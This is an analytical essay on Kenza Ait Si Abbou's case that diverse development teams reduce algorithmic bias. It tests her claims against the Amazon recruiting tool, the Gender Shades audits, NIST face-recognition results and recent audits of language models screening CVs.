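# Kenza Ait Si Abbou on algorithmic bias and diversity in AI development teams

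## Her case for diverse development teams

Kenza Ait Si Abbou is a Moroccan-born engineer, manager and author who explains artificial intelligence (AI) to a general public in Germany. One of her themes is algorithmic bias, meaning systematic errors or outcomes in a computer system that unfairly disadvantage a group of people. She argues that AI systems learn human prejudice from data, and that development teams consisting largely of white men let discriminatory systems reach the market.

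Her case for diverse development teams begins with prejudice in society. People hold prejudices, often without noticing, and act on them in decisions such as hiring. Companies then use records of those decisions as training data, the examples from which a machine-learning system derives its patterns. In dotmagazine's *Unconscious Bias and AI* (2020), an interview with the German internet industry association eco, she said that when people's past choices of the best candidate were biased, a machine used for recruiting reproduces and reinforces that bias.

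In her view, scale makes a biased machine worse than the people it learned from. She told eco that machines repeat our prejudices "with a much greater range and much faster speed than a human being". A year later she made the same point in terms of power in poco.lit.'s *Everyone shares the responsibility of reducing the unconscious bias in artificial intelligence*, a conversation with a platform that was building a translation tool for politically sensitive terms. She compared a prejudiced judge with prejudiced parents at her son's daycare. The parents are unpleasant, but the judge is dangerous because the judge decides what happens to somebody. An AI system holds no office, but "it gains power by being used so much", which she called "a quantitative power". A biased recruiter harms the applicants that recruiter handles, and a colleague may have other prejudices, or fewer, whereas a screening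 tool applies one set of patterns to every applicant.

The development team should catch such faults before release. According to poco.lit., her book describes cognitive bias as thinking only from one's own perspective and assuming that the whole world works the same way. In a homogeneous team, whose members are alike in gender, ethnicity, age or social background, people who test a face recognition system on themselves will not see that it fails for others. When Deutsche Telekom, the German telecommunications company that employed her at the time, asked her for a 2019 article why biased systems reach the market at all, she answered that they are "usually tested by white men" and "work perfectly for white men". This is the best part of her case, because it explains how engineers could release a discriminatory product without being hostile to women or to Black people, or even careless by ordinary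 standards. In the preface to her first book, *Keine Panik, ist nur Technik* (2020) ("Don't panic, it's only technology"), she calls the result "Weiße-Männer-KI", white men's AI, and says that homogeneity in developer teams must urgently change.

Ait Si Abbou told Deutsche Telekom that an ideal development team would have women and men of different ages, skin colours, sexual identities and social backgrounds. The company's writer adds that anthropologists, psychologists, sociologists and linguists would work beside the developers. Her reason was that AI is building the world of tomorrow, and that it shouldn't be left "solely" to "white 25-year-old men in hoodies". On her website, *I am Kenza*, where she uses the surname Ait Si Abbou Lyadini, she writes that everyone should contribute what they know, even people who never write code.

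Demographic background and profession seem to help in different ways, though she doesn't separate them. A Black woman who tests a camera on herself can see whether it works on her face. A linguist's training makes it easier to notice that a translation program makes every scientist male, and the linguist's sex hardly matters. Someone who doubts that demographic diversity improves software could therefore still see a reason to hire linguists.

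One example comes from her own work at Telekom, where she stepped in when colleagues were about to give a chatbot the avatar of a shapely woman. She argued that virtual assistants are there to serve, so always giving them female forms feeds a cliché. The process worked as she says it should, because someone present objected before release. It is impossible to tell from the story whether she objected because she is a woman or because she had already thought a good deal about bias.

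### The same data

Amazon trained a recruiting tool on the records of people it had hired, most of them men, and the tool disadvantaged women. A Deutsche Telekom writer asked Ait Si Abbou whether a highly diverse team would have used the same records. "Perhaps," she said, "but then people would have noticed more quickly that the software was unusable". She added that diverse teams tend to screen their data more closely in advance.

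That "perhaps" concedes a good deal. A company's hiring history is the same whoever reads it, so a diverse team does not by itself bring fairer training data. What remains is a pair of claims about how teams behave, and researchers could test both:

- **Faster detection.** Given the same faulty system, a diverse team finds the fault sooner than a homogeneous team. An experimenter could hand each kind of team a system with a known bias and time them.
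- **Closer screening.** Before training starts, a diverse team examines its data more carefully. Here an experimenter would record what the teams do, for instance whether they count the women in the records or look for proxies, features that let a system infer a trait it was not given, such as a women's college on a CV.

A team might do well at one and badly at the other. Faster detection is also a more modest claim than it sounds, because Amazon found the problem itself. The gain would be the time saved, and its value depends on how the tool affects applicants in the meantime.

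Before a 2019 hackathon (a short contest in which teams build software) called #AIHack4Diversity, Ait Si Abbou told Deutsche Telekom that the event would "show how diverse teams can often achieve better results than homogeneous teams". TU Dresden's *Jeannine and her team win the first-place at Telekom's A.I. hackathon* (2019) describes seven competing teams of six or seven people, each mixed in background, nationality, age and gender. The event couldn't show that diverse teams do better, because there was no homogeneous team to compare them with.

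### What happens after release

She holds developers only partly responsible for algorithmic bias. By 2021, poco.lit. reports, she thought the media sometimes treated the problem too one-sidedly. Homogeneous teams are "of course part of the problem", she said, but self-learning systems keep learning from their users after release, so "society is just as responsible as the development team". When her interviewers complained that translation programs nearly always render "scientist" as the masculine German *Wissenschaftler*, she replied that the programs had learned this from us. A machine that learns from people's writing won't use gender-inclusive language if most of them don't.

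*Diversity in Media Coverage and the Social Consequences of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of about 600 pieces from nine news outlets between December 2022 and November 2023, partly tests her complaint. It found that coverage focused heavily on discrimination based on gender and race and gave other inequalities little or no attention. This is a different kind of one-sidedness from the one she objected to, which was about who gets the blame.

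The claim that users are "just as responsible" is hard to accept as it stands. Users mostly can't see what their clicks teach a system, and the company decides whether it learns from clicks at all. Many systems do not change between releases. Ait Si Abbou partly concedes this when she says that people who don't know they are steering a machine cannot steer it consciously, which is also why she writes popular books. Once they know, she argues, they must weigh "the consequences of every like", but one person's like changes almost nothing. In *Fighting Bias in AI*, a talk about what ordinary people can do, Ben Dov (2025) raised the more workable possibility that people harmed by a biased system could act together, since these systems often depend on users' data.

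Her clearest example of a system learning after release comes from recruiting. She gave it to herCAREER, a German careers platform for women, and African Shapers' *Kenza Ait Si Abbou* contains an English translation. In her example, developers have rid a hiring system of discrimination, but human recruiters still screen the candidates. The system then learns from their choices who counts as qualified, and the bias returns.

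Such a feedback loop, in which biased decisions become new data for the system to learn from, can make matters worse without anyone becoming more prejudiced. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that the corrected tool sends fifty women and fifty men, all equally able, to interview. Recruiters hire ten of the women and twenty of the men. In the new training data, men now appear twice as likely to be good candidates, and the tool can pick this up through a proxy even without data on applicants' sex. Next time it sends forty women and sixty men. Recruiters hire at the same rates as before, taking eight women and twenty-four men, so women's share of the hires falls from a third to a quarter.

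A diverse development team does not break this cycle on its own, because the prejudice enters through the recruiters. Ait Si Abbou concludes that developers must constantly check that the system is robust against bias, which she says is hard but "certainly easier than getting bias out of people's heads". She is probably right that a company can correct software more easily than its staff, although in her own example the software keeps learning from the staff.

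### Checks and requirements

When herCAREER asked her how to solve the problem of algorithmic bias, Ait Si Abbou listed questions about the whole development process. She asked whether the data are the right ones and representative enough, whether the logic is neutral, whether the team has tested the software enough, whether the developers know about cognitive biases and can recognise and remove them, and whether the team is diverse enough. Only the last question is about who is in the team. A homogeneous team could address the others, and diversity alone would not ensure that a team did so.

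Amazon's records may have been representative in the sense that they accurately reflected its past hires. Ait Si Abbou touches on this issue when she discusses image searches for mathematics professors, which return mostly white men. She grants that such results could be said to reflect the world as it is. Developers must then decide whether the system should reproduce present conditions or aim for better ones, and they cannot settle that by checking the data. A mixed team might help here because more of the people affected would have a say in the decision, a benefit largely separate from spotting faults sooner.

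She also wants the rules of development to change. She told eco that equal opportunity belongs in the design phase of an AI application, among the minimum requirements and in quality assurance, and should not be "just a 'nice to have'". The distinction matters near a deadline, when teams drop optional features but still have to meet the minimum requirements. She knew this would cost money, and said that companies would have to change their strategies so that short-term profit no longer comes first. A passage on social responsibility in the annual report would not be enough. Ben Dov's account suggests that she was right to focus on companies' priorities: researchers have developed many methods for making machine learning fairer, but companies rarely use them because they can reduce performance and most laws don't yet require them.

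### Why there are so few women

Even a company that accepted this argument would have trouble finding women to hire. Hochschule Pforzheim's *Gender gap and AI*, an undated page from a German university of applied sciences, puts women's share of tech jobs in the EU at 22 per cent and their share of AI professionals in Germany at around 20 per cent. These figures are rough and not recent. The Swiss platform ellexx was already giving 22 per cent for European companies before Mira Murati left her post as OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2024.

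A headcount also doesn't show how work is divided within a team. Prietl (2024), writing for the Swiss federal commission for women's issues, says that men more often work in machine learning and data engineering, which are better paid and more respected than data cleaning and preparation. Women are also scarce in top management. This is important to Ait Si Abbou's argument because a team can look mixed on paper while men decide what to build and when it is ready, and a woman who notices a fault in the data still needs somebody to listen.

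In the herCAREER interview, her own explanation begins in childhood. She cites unnamed studies showing that girls and boys are equally interested in mathematics and technology up to the age of six. Parents then take their sons to robotics classes much more often than their daughters, she says, and interests drift apart from about twelve, as puberty fixes the roles of women and men. She thinks universities contribute too. Professors have told her that computer science has a very male curriculum, and that many more women enrol when the course is "environmental computing" or "social computing". She sees "patriarchal power structures, not their lack of skills" behind these patterns. In the early days of computing, she says, secretaries programmed the machines, and men pushed them out once the work looked interesting and well paid. She points to the film *Hidden Figures*, but its heroines were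 mathematicians at NASA, so it illustrates women's early part in computing better than it does the story of the secretaries.

Her team at Telekom lends some support to the view that ability is not the obstacle, though it is only one team. It was spread across Germany, Slovakia, Poland, Hungary and Russia, and she credited its relatively high share of women to the Eastern European specialists. She says little about women who are already in the profession and have children. In VDE dialog's *Showing young women and girls what electrical engineering is all about* (2023), Isabell Wirth, a mother of two, complains that company projects rarely allow part-time work. Professor Nicola Marsden, in Bechtle's *Artificial intelligence has what it takes to create a world*, wants male role models who take parental leave, and notes that men who do so often meet resistance.

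Ait Si Abbou's remedies follow from her diagnosis and mostly aim to bring women and girls into the field. She wrote a children's book, *Meine Freundin Roxy* ("My Friend Roxy"), to interest young readers in robotics. She wants schools to start digital education early, and society to retrain adults on a large scale instead of leaving this to employers. In 2018 she started a hackathon for women only. Tableau's *Women in data hack for gender equality at HACK4Ladies Berlin*, a sponsor's account, reports that 91 participants worked in teams of six, each with a mentor, on 15 and 16 November. The winning team, A(I)thena, received 5,000 euros for an app meant to keep unconscious bias out of job applications, according to Deutsche Telekom's *First AI-Hackathon for women at Telekom* (2018).

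The event also gave Telekom the idea for a job-advert checker, which it was prototyping in 2019. The software looks for words and phrases that could discourage some people from applying. Telekom's writer gives the example of "assertive software engineer", which might put off a woman who values teamwork. The 2019 article reports no trial, so it is unclear whether better wording brought in more women. Better wording also can't help if women never see the advert. ellexx's *Wenn Algorithmen rekrutieren* describes an experiment in which the organisation AlgorithmWatch placed job adverts on Facebook, including some for lorry drivers and childcare workers, and found that the platform targeted them by gender.

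### Do women solve other problems?

When herCAREER asked whether women use technology to solve problems that men would not, Ait Si Abbou said yes, of course: "Mostly, they solve other problems." She said the purpose of a technology matters much more to women than the technology itself. She had felt this as a student in Valencia, when a neural networks course showed her that AI could help diagnose breast cancer. The founder of the toy robot company Robo Wunderkind had told her about a workshop where girls built a robot for a veterinary hospital.

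This is thin evidence for a claim about women in general, and the hackathon adds little to it. The winning team said the diversity problem mattered most to them, but the organisers had set that problem, along with others on mobility and social media, and no men took part for comparison. Ait Si Abbou had been more careful before the event, when she said in Deutsche Telekom's *We want to make hackathons more attractive for women* that ancestry, gender and age show in every solution, and that the aim was not to develop a "feminine" one.

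The claim is also hard to reconcile with her account of why women are missing from the field. If social pressure makes girls' and boys' interests diverge at puberty, then women's preference for socially useful computing is partly a product of the roles she objects to. Courses built around that preference may well attract more women, which would be worthwhile, but they could also steer women towards socially minded work at the edge of the field and leave the core of machine learning to men, much as Prietl describes.

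Her argument about testing requires only that people notice when a product fails them, so she doesn't need this claim. A woman whose voice a speech system misunderstands will notice the failure whether she came into computing for the environment or for the mathematics. The simpler idea that experience affects what a person sees does help her case. On her website, she says that as a woman she brings a different perspective from her male colleagues, and she also credits her twenty years abroad and her social and professional background. This version of the idea supports a diverse team without making claims about what women as such are interested in.

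### Haste and autonomous agents

In a 2023 interview with HTGF, a German start-up investor (*Interview with Kenza Ait Si Abbou*), she gave another reason why biased systems reach the public. She said that under fierce competition, companies sometimes use the technology too soon and discover algorithmic bias or privacy problems only once it is in use. She thought an excessive concern with profit made the haste worse. In 2019 her explanation had been that the testers were all alike. Both explanations can be true, but they call for different measures, since a diverse team on a short deadline has little time to notice problems. Her earlier demand that fairness be a minimum requirement looks more useful against this pressure than a change in recruitment.

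Three years later, discussion had moved on to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In *Ait Si Abbou*, an interview for the Austrian magazine *trend*, Pucker (2026) asked her about young people's job prospects and the changing world of work. Team diversity did not come up, but given the subject, that is no reason to think she had changed her mind. She said that agents work only where data quality, technical infrastructure and governance are in order. With poor data or badly integrated processes, an agent makes wrong decisions. People often sense when something doesn't fit, and autonomous systems partly remove this safeguard.

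She was thinking of business processes, with contract analysis as her example. But her case for diverse teams also depends on someone noticing that a result looks odd. If an agent acts on the result before anyone checks it, that person has to notice the problem earlier, while the team is still choosing the data and testing the system.

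## Her examples from hiring and facial recognition

Ait Si Abbou explains algorithmic bias mainly through Amazon's recruiting tool and facial recognition that fails on Black women. Both cases are real, but Deutsche Telekom's 2019 article describes them differently from the original reports, in ways that matter for her argument.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The first public account of Amazon's recruiting tool was a Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which drew on five anonymous sources who knew the project. From 2014, Amazon's specialists built programs that rated job candidates from one to five stars. The team, in Edinburgh, grew to about a dozen people. They made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the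 ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and any CV containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It favoured verbs like "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often.

Amazon made the programs neutral to those terms, but couldn't be sure the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. By the start of 2017 it had disbanded the team, only partly because of the bias. According to Dastin's informants, the tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were almost random. Ait Si Abbou's general explanation of biased products, that they work perfectly for the white men who test them, fits this case badly because the tool didn't work well for anybody.

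No one seems to know whether the tool kept any woman from getting a job. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations.

The two accounts differ on the training data. In Deutsche Telekom's version, the system learned from past hires, most of them men, and concluded, "logically enough", that being male was an important criterion. Dastin describes CVs submitted to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men, but doesn't say whether the models were also trained on who got the job. The difference matters because the tool could have learned from prejudiced recruiters only if its training data included their hiring decisions.

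### What mostly male records teach a machine

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 men and 200 women, equally able, apply to a company, and that 30 per cent of the women's CVs and none of the men's contain the word "women's". Recruiters might hire a fifth of each sex, or a quarter of the men and only a tenth of the women.

| | Equal hiring rates | Unequal hiring rates |
|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 160 of 800 (20%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |
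| Women hired | 40 of 200 (20%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Men's share of hires | 80% | 91% |
| Successful CVs with "women's" | 12 of 200 (6%) | 6 of 220 (2.7%) |
| Rejected CVs with "women's" | 48 of 800 (6%) | 54 of 780 (6.9%) |

If men and women are hired at equal rates, four out of five hires are men, but knowing an applicant's sex doesn't help a model predict who gets hired. The word "women's" is as common on successful CVs as on rejected ones, so marking it down wouldn't help either. So the conclusion that Deutsche Telekom's writer calls logical doesn't follow.

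If recruiters have hired women at a lower rate than men, a model that predicts hiring will score women lower, because doing so makes its predictions more accurate. This is how, in Ait Si Abbou's account, the machine takes over the recruiters' prejudice.

However, developers can also build a tool that ignores rejected applicants and scores CVs by how closely they resemble those of past hires. Suppose 30 per cent of the men mention a men's sports team. With equal hiring rates, that phrase appears on 24 per cent of successful CVs and "women's" on 6 per cent, so a tool that rewards common features will favour the men's phrase, although neither phrase affected anyone's chances of being hired. With unequal rates, the gap grows to 27 per cent against less than 3. If the developers instead train the tool on all 1,000 applications, the figures are again 24 and 6 per cent, so it disadvantages women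 even without data on recruiters' decisions.

In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues that software that looks for CVs like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. Her reading fits the Reuters report, though neither text explains how the models produced their star ratings.

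If Goodman is right, Ait Si Abbou's comment on the case needs correcting. She told Deutsche Telekom that the data, "and not the algorithm itself, may well be the problem". In the example with equal hiring rates, developers using the same applications get a fair tool if they ask who got hired and an unfair one if they ask who looks familiar. Inspecting the data more closely would not reveal that they had asked the wrong question.

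### Why deleting the sex field fails

Removing applicants' sex from the records achieves little in the example with unequal rates, because "women's" is still rarer on successful CVs than on rejected ones and the model can learn from the word instead. Amazon's developers could neutralise one such proxy at a time, but a model that processes 50,000 terms can combine many weak ones. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites research suggesting that employers also infer gender from other signals in a CV.

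Recent language models respond to proxies too. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership of a college alumni network to anonymised CVs. Some CVs named the historically Black institutions Howard or Morehouse, and others named the predominantly white Georgetown or Emory. This detail was enough to bias the models' decisions. The researchers acknowledge that a college also signals prestige and region, but the bias shrank when they neutralised the models' internal representation of race, so race probably explains much of it.

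Deleting the field for applicants' sex also leaves a company unable to check whether its tool treats women and men alike.

### The 99 and 75 per cent figures

Deutsche Telekom's writer says facial recognition is 99 per cent accurate for white men and 75 per cent accurate for Black women, but names no source. The most likely source is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit (a test of a system's results for different groups) published the year before. Buolamwini and Gebru had noticed that light-skinned people made up about 80 per cent of one photo collection used to test such software and 86 per cent of another, so they assembled their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers classed the three lightest types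 as "lighter" and the rest as "darker".

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Each product had to say whether a face was male or female. These were the error rates:

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
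| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The figure of 99 per cent for white men is about right. For darker women, the three products were correct 79, 66 and 65 per cent of the time, an average of 70. The 75 per cent figure is within that range but matches neither the average nor any single product. It may be rounded or come from another source.

The description of the task is a more serious problem. Gender classification means choosing between two labels for one face, so a coin toss would be right about half the time. Facial recognition means deciding whether two pictures show the same person, or finding a person in a collection of pictures. Buolamwini and Gebru tested only gender classification, so their results don't measure how often a system would mistake one Black woman for another.

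Face++ was as accurate on darker men as on lighter men and did much worse on women of either skin type, which complicates the idea that these products work for white men and fail everyone else. Poor photographs don't explain the pattern, since it persisted among the South African portraits, which were of consistent quality. The companies had disclosed nothing about their training data, so the researchers could only suggest that the faces of darker women, or their ways of presenting themselves as women, were rare in it.

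Her examples gave stronger support to her point about testing. Across all the portraits, the products were right between 88 and 94 per cent of the time, which a company might well consider good enough to sell. Their failure on darker-skinned women showed up only when someone calculated the results for those women separately.

### The follow-up audit

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and error rates for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The largest fall must have been at IBM or Face++, since Microsoft started at 20.8 per cent, and it left an error rate of about 4 per cent. The figures in Telekom's 2019 article were therefore already out of date for the products in the original study.

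Other companies still had the problem. Amazon's product misclassified 31 per cent of darker-skinned women, and the product from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5 per cent. This suggests that public embarrassment pushed the first three companies to improve, but the researchers tested Amazon and Kairos only once, so they could not tell whether those two had been improving as well.

In *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*, O'Brien (2019) reports Amazon's objection that the audit confused facial analysis with facial recognition and did not test the service as it was meant to be used. Researchers including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio replied that bias in one kind of system raises concern about the other, especially in police work. Amazon was right about the distinction, and the same criticism applies to Telekom's article. But as the researchers argued,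 the distinction was no defence, because a fault in gender classification is a good reason to test identification, which has to be measured separately.

### Face recognition now

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes those measurements on algorithms that companies submit. It distinguishes false negatives, where the algorithm fails to match two pictures of the same person, from false positives, where it matches pictures of two different people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* links false negatives mainly to poor pictures, such as an underexposed photograph of someone with dark skin. False positives vary between groups even when the pictures are good, possibly because the training data contained too few people from some groups.

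Facial recognition is now very accurate overall. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report, notes that the best system in one NIST test missed about one true match in 800. But false positive rates still differ widely between demographic groups. In NIST's March 2025 results, the top algorithm wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 among West African women over 65. Averaged over the ten best algorithms, the false positive rate was 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans and 4.6 times higher for women than for men.

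The most extreme comparison involves small groups, which makes it unreliable. NIST also uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, and wrong names on visa photographs may inflate the rates for some countries. The report cites the chief scientist of a leading company as saying that racial differences in practice are closer to a factor of 1.5. Even so, faulty records seem unlikely to explain all of the differences, because on the same test Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing narrowed their gaps by region, sex and age over successive versions, while SenseTime's grew.

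When an algorithm searches a whole database, the database's make-up also affects how often it raises false alarms. In one example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, false alarms were about 200 times more frequent for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. The database held more than three times as many East Asian women, which gave the algorithm more chances to pick a wrong one. In another example, the rate was 19 times higher for West African women than for Eastern European women, but the database contained fewer West African women, so their number can't be the reason.

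British police had the same problem. They make around 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of independent tests acknowledges that in limited circumstances the algorithm was more likely to return wrong results for some groups. At one of the lower settings, this happened in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the replacement algorithm, from Idemia, has settings with no significant variation between groups. This is encouraging, but the result depends on the police using those settings.

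### Language models that read CVs

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to screen applicants, and recent audits of such models often find the opposite of the bias against women in Amazon's tool. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name, and asked whether to call each applicant. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. Its racial gap was close to the 1.6 points that a field experiment had found among large American employers. None of the models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white or male applicants. Most favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points, and women, by up to 5.8. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

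Those profiles were short and the instructions were simple. Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates. Differences in interview rates then reached 12 per cent, always in favour of Black and female candidates, even though they had told the models not to discriminate. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias. Editing the models' internal representations of race and gender reduced the differences to below 2.5 per cent.

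Models do not favour women on every measure. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were up to three times more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man but recommended lower pay for her, in some cases around 89 cents to his dollar. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared the same CVs with and without names. Some models scored the named versions lower and others scored them higher, in several cases for men and women alike. An audit that only compares women with men would miss a penalty that applies to both.

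One of the newest studies, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026), found evidence to the contrary. It asked six small, freely available models how well a job suited a candidate. Women scored lower than men when the advert used competitive language, and gentler, more cooperative wording reduced the penalty. The competitive adverts also had different job titles, such as "Regional Director" rather than "Patient Care Coordinator", so the models may have been reacting partly to the occupation. The models were also matching people to jobs, which is not quite the same as screening CVs.

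The newer models' bias against men doesn't fit Ait Si Abbou's account, which suggests that machines simply repeat society's prejudices. Gao and colleagues think that later stages of training, in which developers correct a model's behaviour, have reversed the original bias, though they did not test this explanation. She can fairly reply that people are still shaping the machine, and that a tool which disadvantages men is biased too. But nobody can now tell from the prejudices in the training data which group a system will harm, and a team that looks only for harm to women would miss the bias these audits most often found. The audits also can't settle disputes about particular products. In June 2026 a US judge ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

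### Her smaller examples

Deutsche Telekom's article cites the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* for the claim that career portals show top jobs to women less often than to men. The article gives no figures, but AlgorithmWatch's experiment with job adverts on Facebook makes the claim plausible. Her worry about the wording of adverts has better evidence. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite research from 2011 in which words such as "competitive" and "dominant" weakened women's sense that they would belong in a job.

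According to the article, medical systems are also trained more often on data from male patients and diagnose women much less accurately. It cites no system or study, so the size of the problem remains unknown. Buolamwini and Gebru raise the related problem that nobody can check whether software for detecting skin cancer works on dark skin if the images include no information about skin type.

After searching for images of mathematics professors, Ait Si Abbou searched for *female* mathematics professors. The first picture showed a woman, but the second showed a man. The profession's gender balance can't justify that result, because she had asked for women.

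Machine translation can exaggerate the pattern it learns. Suppose 70 per cent of the scientists in the training texts are men. A program that always picks the more likely German form will write the masculine *Wissenschaftler* every time, turning 70 per cent into 100. Ait Si Abbou told poco.lit. that such programs reflect social norms, but in this case the result would be more one-sided than the norms themselves.

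### Data, testing or team

The medical example is a fault in the data, if the article describes it correctly. The translation example also starts with faulty data, but the rule for choosing a word makes the problem worse. Amazon's tool is harder to classify. If the developers scored applicants by their likeness to past hires, that decision could have harmed women even if past hiring had been perfectly fair. Any tester could have quickly found the fault in the search for female professors.

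*Gender Shades* mainly exposed a fault in how companies tested their systems. Whatever caused the errors, the companies could have found them by measuring error rates for darker-skinned women separately. British police had been using facial recognition on their national database for ten years when the government commissioned an independent test in 2023.

None of the examples shows that the team was at fault. Dastin gives the size of Amazon's team but not its make-up, and Buolamwini and Gebru examined products rather than the people who built them. The best support for Ait Si Abbou is how Buolamwini and Gebru's audit began. O'Brien reports that Buolamwini started her research after some software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She noticed a failure that a white tester could easily have missed, but she was a graduate student at MIT, not a member of the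 teams that built the products, and the products were already on sale.

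## Whether diverse teams make AI fairer

The main alternatives to Ait Si Abbou's view come from other campaigners against discriminatory AI. They look for the remedy in law and testing, in the power of staff to object, or in the purpose of the system itself, though they don't defend homogeneous teams.

### Law and testing

Angela Müller runs AlgorithmWatch CH, the Swiss branch of the organisation behind the Facebook job advert experiment. Knobel (2024) asked her in *Es geht nicht darum, Technologie zu verteufeln* whether poor data were the biggest problem, and she replied that algorithmic discrimination has many causes. One of them is the people who use a system. Police officers and recruiters tend to follow its recommendation, so software meant only to make a prediction in effect makes the decision. Even a diverse development team is not present when this happens.

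Like Ait Si Abbou, Müller compares machines with judges, but she draws a different lesson. A court documents even a biased judge's decision, and the convicted person can appeal. People often don't know that an algorithm has assessed them, which makes it hard to contest the result. Müller therefore wants stronger protection against discrimination in Swiss private business, assessments of how a system affects fundamental rights, and a right for organisations to sue on behalf of many people at once.

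Her colleague Pia Sombetzki makes a similar argument in GesellschaftsReport BW's *Zwischen Fortschritt und Vorurteil* (2025), a report on AI and gender equality in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. Asked how anyone can help make AI development fair, she named binding EU standards and public pressure. She said Microsoft improved its safeguards after AlgorithmWatch showed that language models were spreading false information about elections.

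The case for this approach is strong because a law binds every company that sells in a market, whoever works there. A regulator can also check whether a company measured its error rates, but can hardly check whether the right person would have noticed a fault. Still, neither Müller nor Sombetzki says that rules should come before diverse teams. Müller wants women's perspectives to shape the design of algorithms and developers to involve the people affected. Sombetzki's interview appears in a report that lists male-dominated teams as one of the three main causes of bias and calls for diverse ones.

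The same report gives an example of a bias that is easier to measure than to notice. In July 2025 its researchers asked ChatGPT fifty times for a short career success story from Baden-Württemberg. Of the stories, 26 were about women and 24 about men, but the men employed 26 people on average and the women 12. The researchers then requested ten letters of recommendation each for "Anna" and "Jonas", both starting out in IT. Three of Jonas's letters recommended him for a permanent job and three for a responsible position, while none of Anna's did either. A woman reading one of these letters would have had little reason to object, because the pattern appeared only when the researchers collected the answers and counted.

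### The power to object

Noticing a fault achieves little if managers can ignore the person who noticed it. Schelenz's lecture at the University of Tübingen, *Diversität und Diskriminierung durch KI* (2024), opens with the case of Timnit Gebru, Buolamwini's co-author on *Gender Shades*. Gebru, a Black woman with Ethiopian roots, held a leading post in AI ethics at Google. She and her colleagues wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including biased data and environmental harm. According to Schelenz, Google dismissed her in connection with that paper. Schelenz also cites critics who see the case as typical of how the industry treats Black women and others who speak out about injustice.

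Google says Gebru resigned. In an email to staff in December 2020, Jeff Dean, then head of its AI research, wrote that the paper ignored relevant research and did not meet the company's standard for publication. He wrote that Gebru had said she would leave unless Google met several conditions, including telling her whom it had consulted about the paper, and that Google accepted her decision. Gebru maintains that Google fired her.

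Gebru and Google disagree about who ended her employment and whether the objections to the paper were sound. On either account, a senior expert clashed with her managers over a critical paper and lost. That supports the view that a company can hire people who see problems and still not act on what they see. It is weaker evidence about development teams, because Gebru was a researcher writing about a whole class of systems, not a developer trying to stop the release of a product.

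Authority also mattered in Ait Si Abbou's own story about the chatbot avatar. She could step in because her colleagues listened. Colleagues elsewhere may not listen. GesellschaftsReport BW cites research showing that women in IT often receive less recognition and less support for promotion, and leave the industry much more often than men. A company that recruits a diverse team without changing how it treats people may not keep that team for long. Making fairness a minimum requirement, as she demands, would help because a junior tester could then point to a rule instead of having to win an argument with a manager.

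### When the use is the problem

Some systems would be objectionable even if they worked equally well for everyone, and Schelenz argues that facial recognition is one of them. She calls Buolamwini's balanced collection of portraits a very important step, but adds that greater accuracy on dark-skinned faces also makes surveillance more efficient. If the police use the technology mainly where minorities spend their time, a more accurate product helps them surveil those minorities. A company can also make such a product look respectable by advertising its attention to diversity.

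Buolamwini reached a similar conclusion after her audit had succeeded. In *Dr. Joy Buolamwini wants AI to see everyone*, an interview on the podcast Pioneers of AI, she recalls that IBM answered her almost at once, invited her to its headquarters and had a new model for her to test. Soon afterwards she learned of a report that IBM had worked with the New York police on tools for searching surveillance video by features such as hair colour. She says she was glad that companies were paying attention to the gaps in accuracy, "but accurate systems can be abused".

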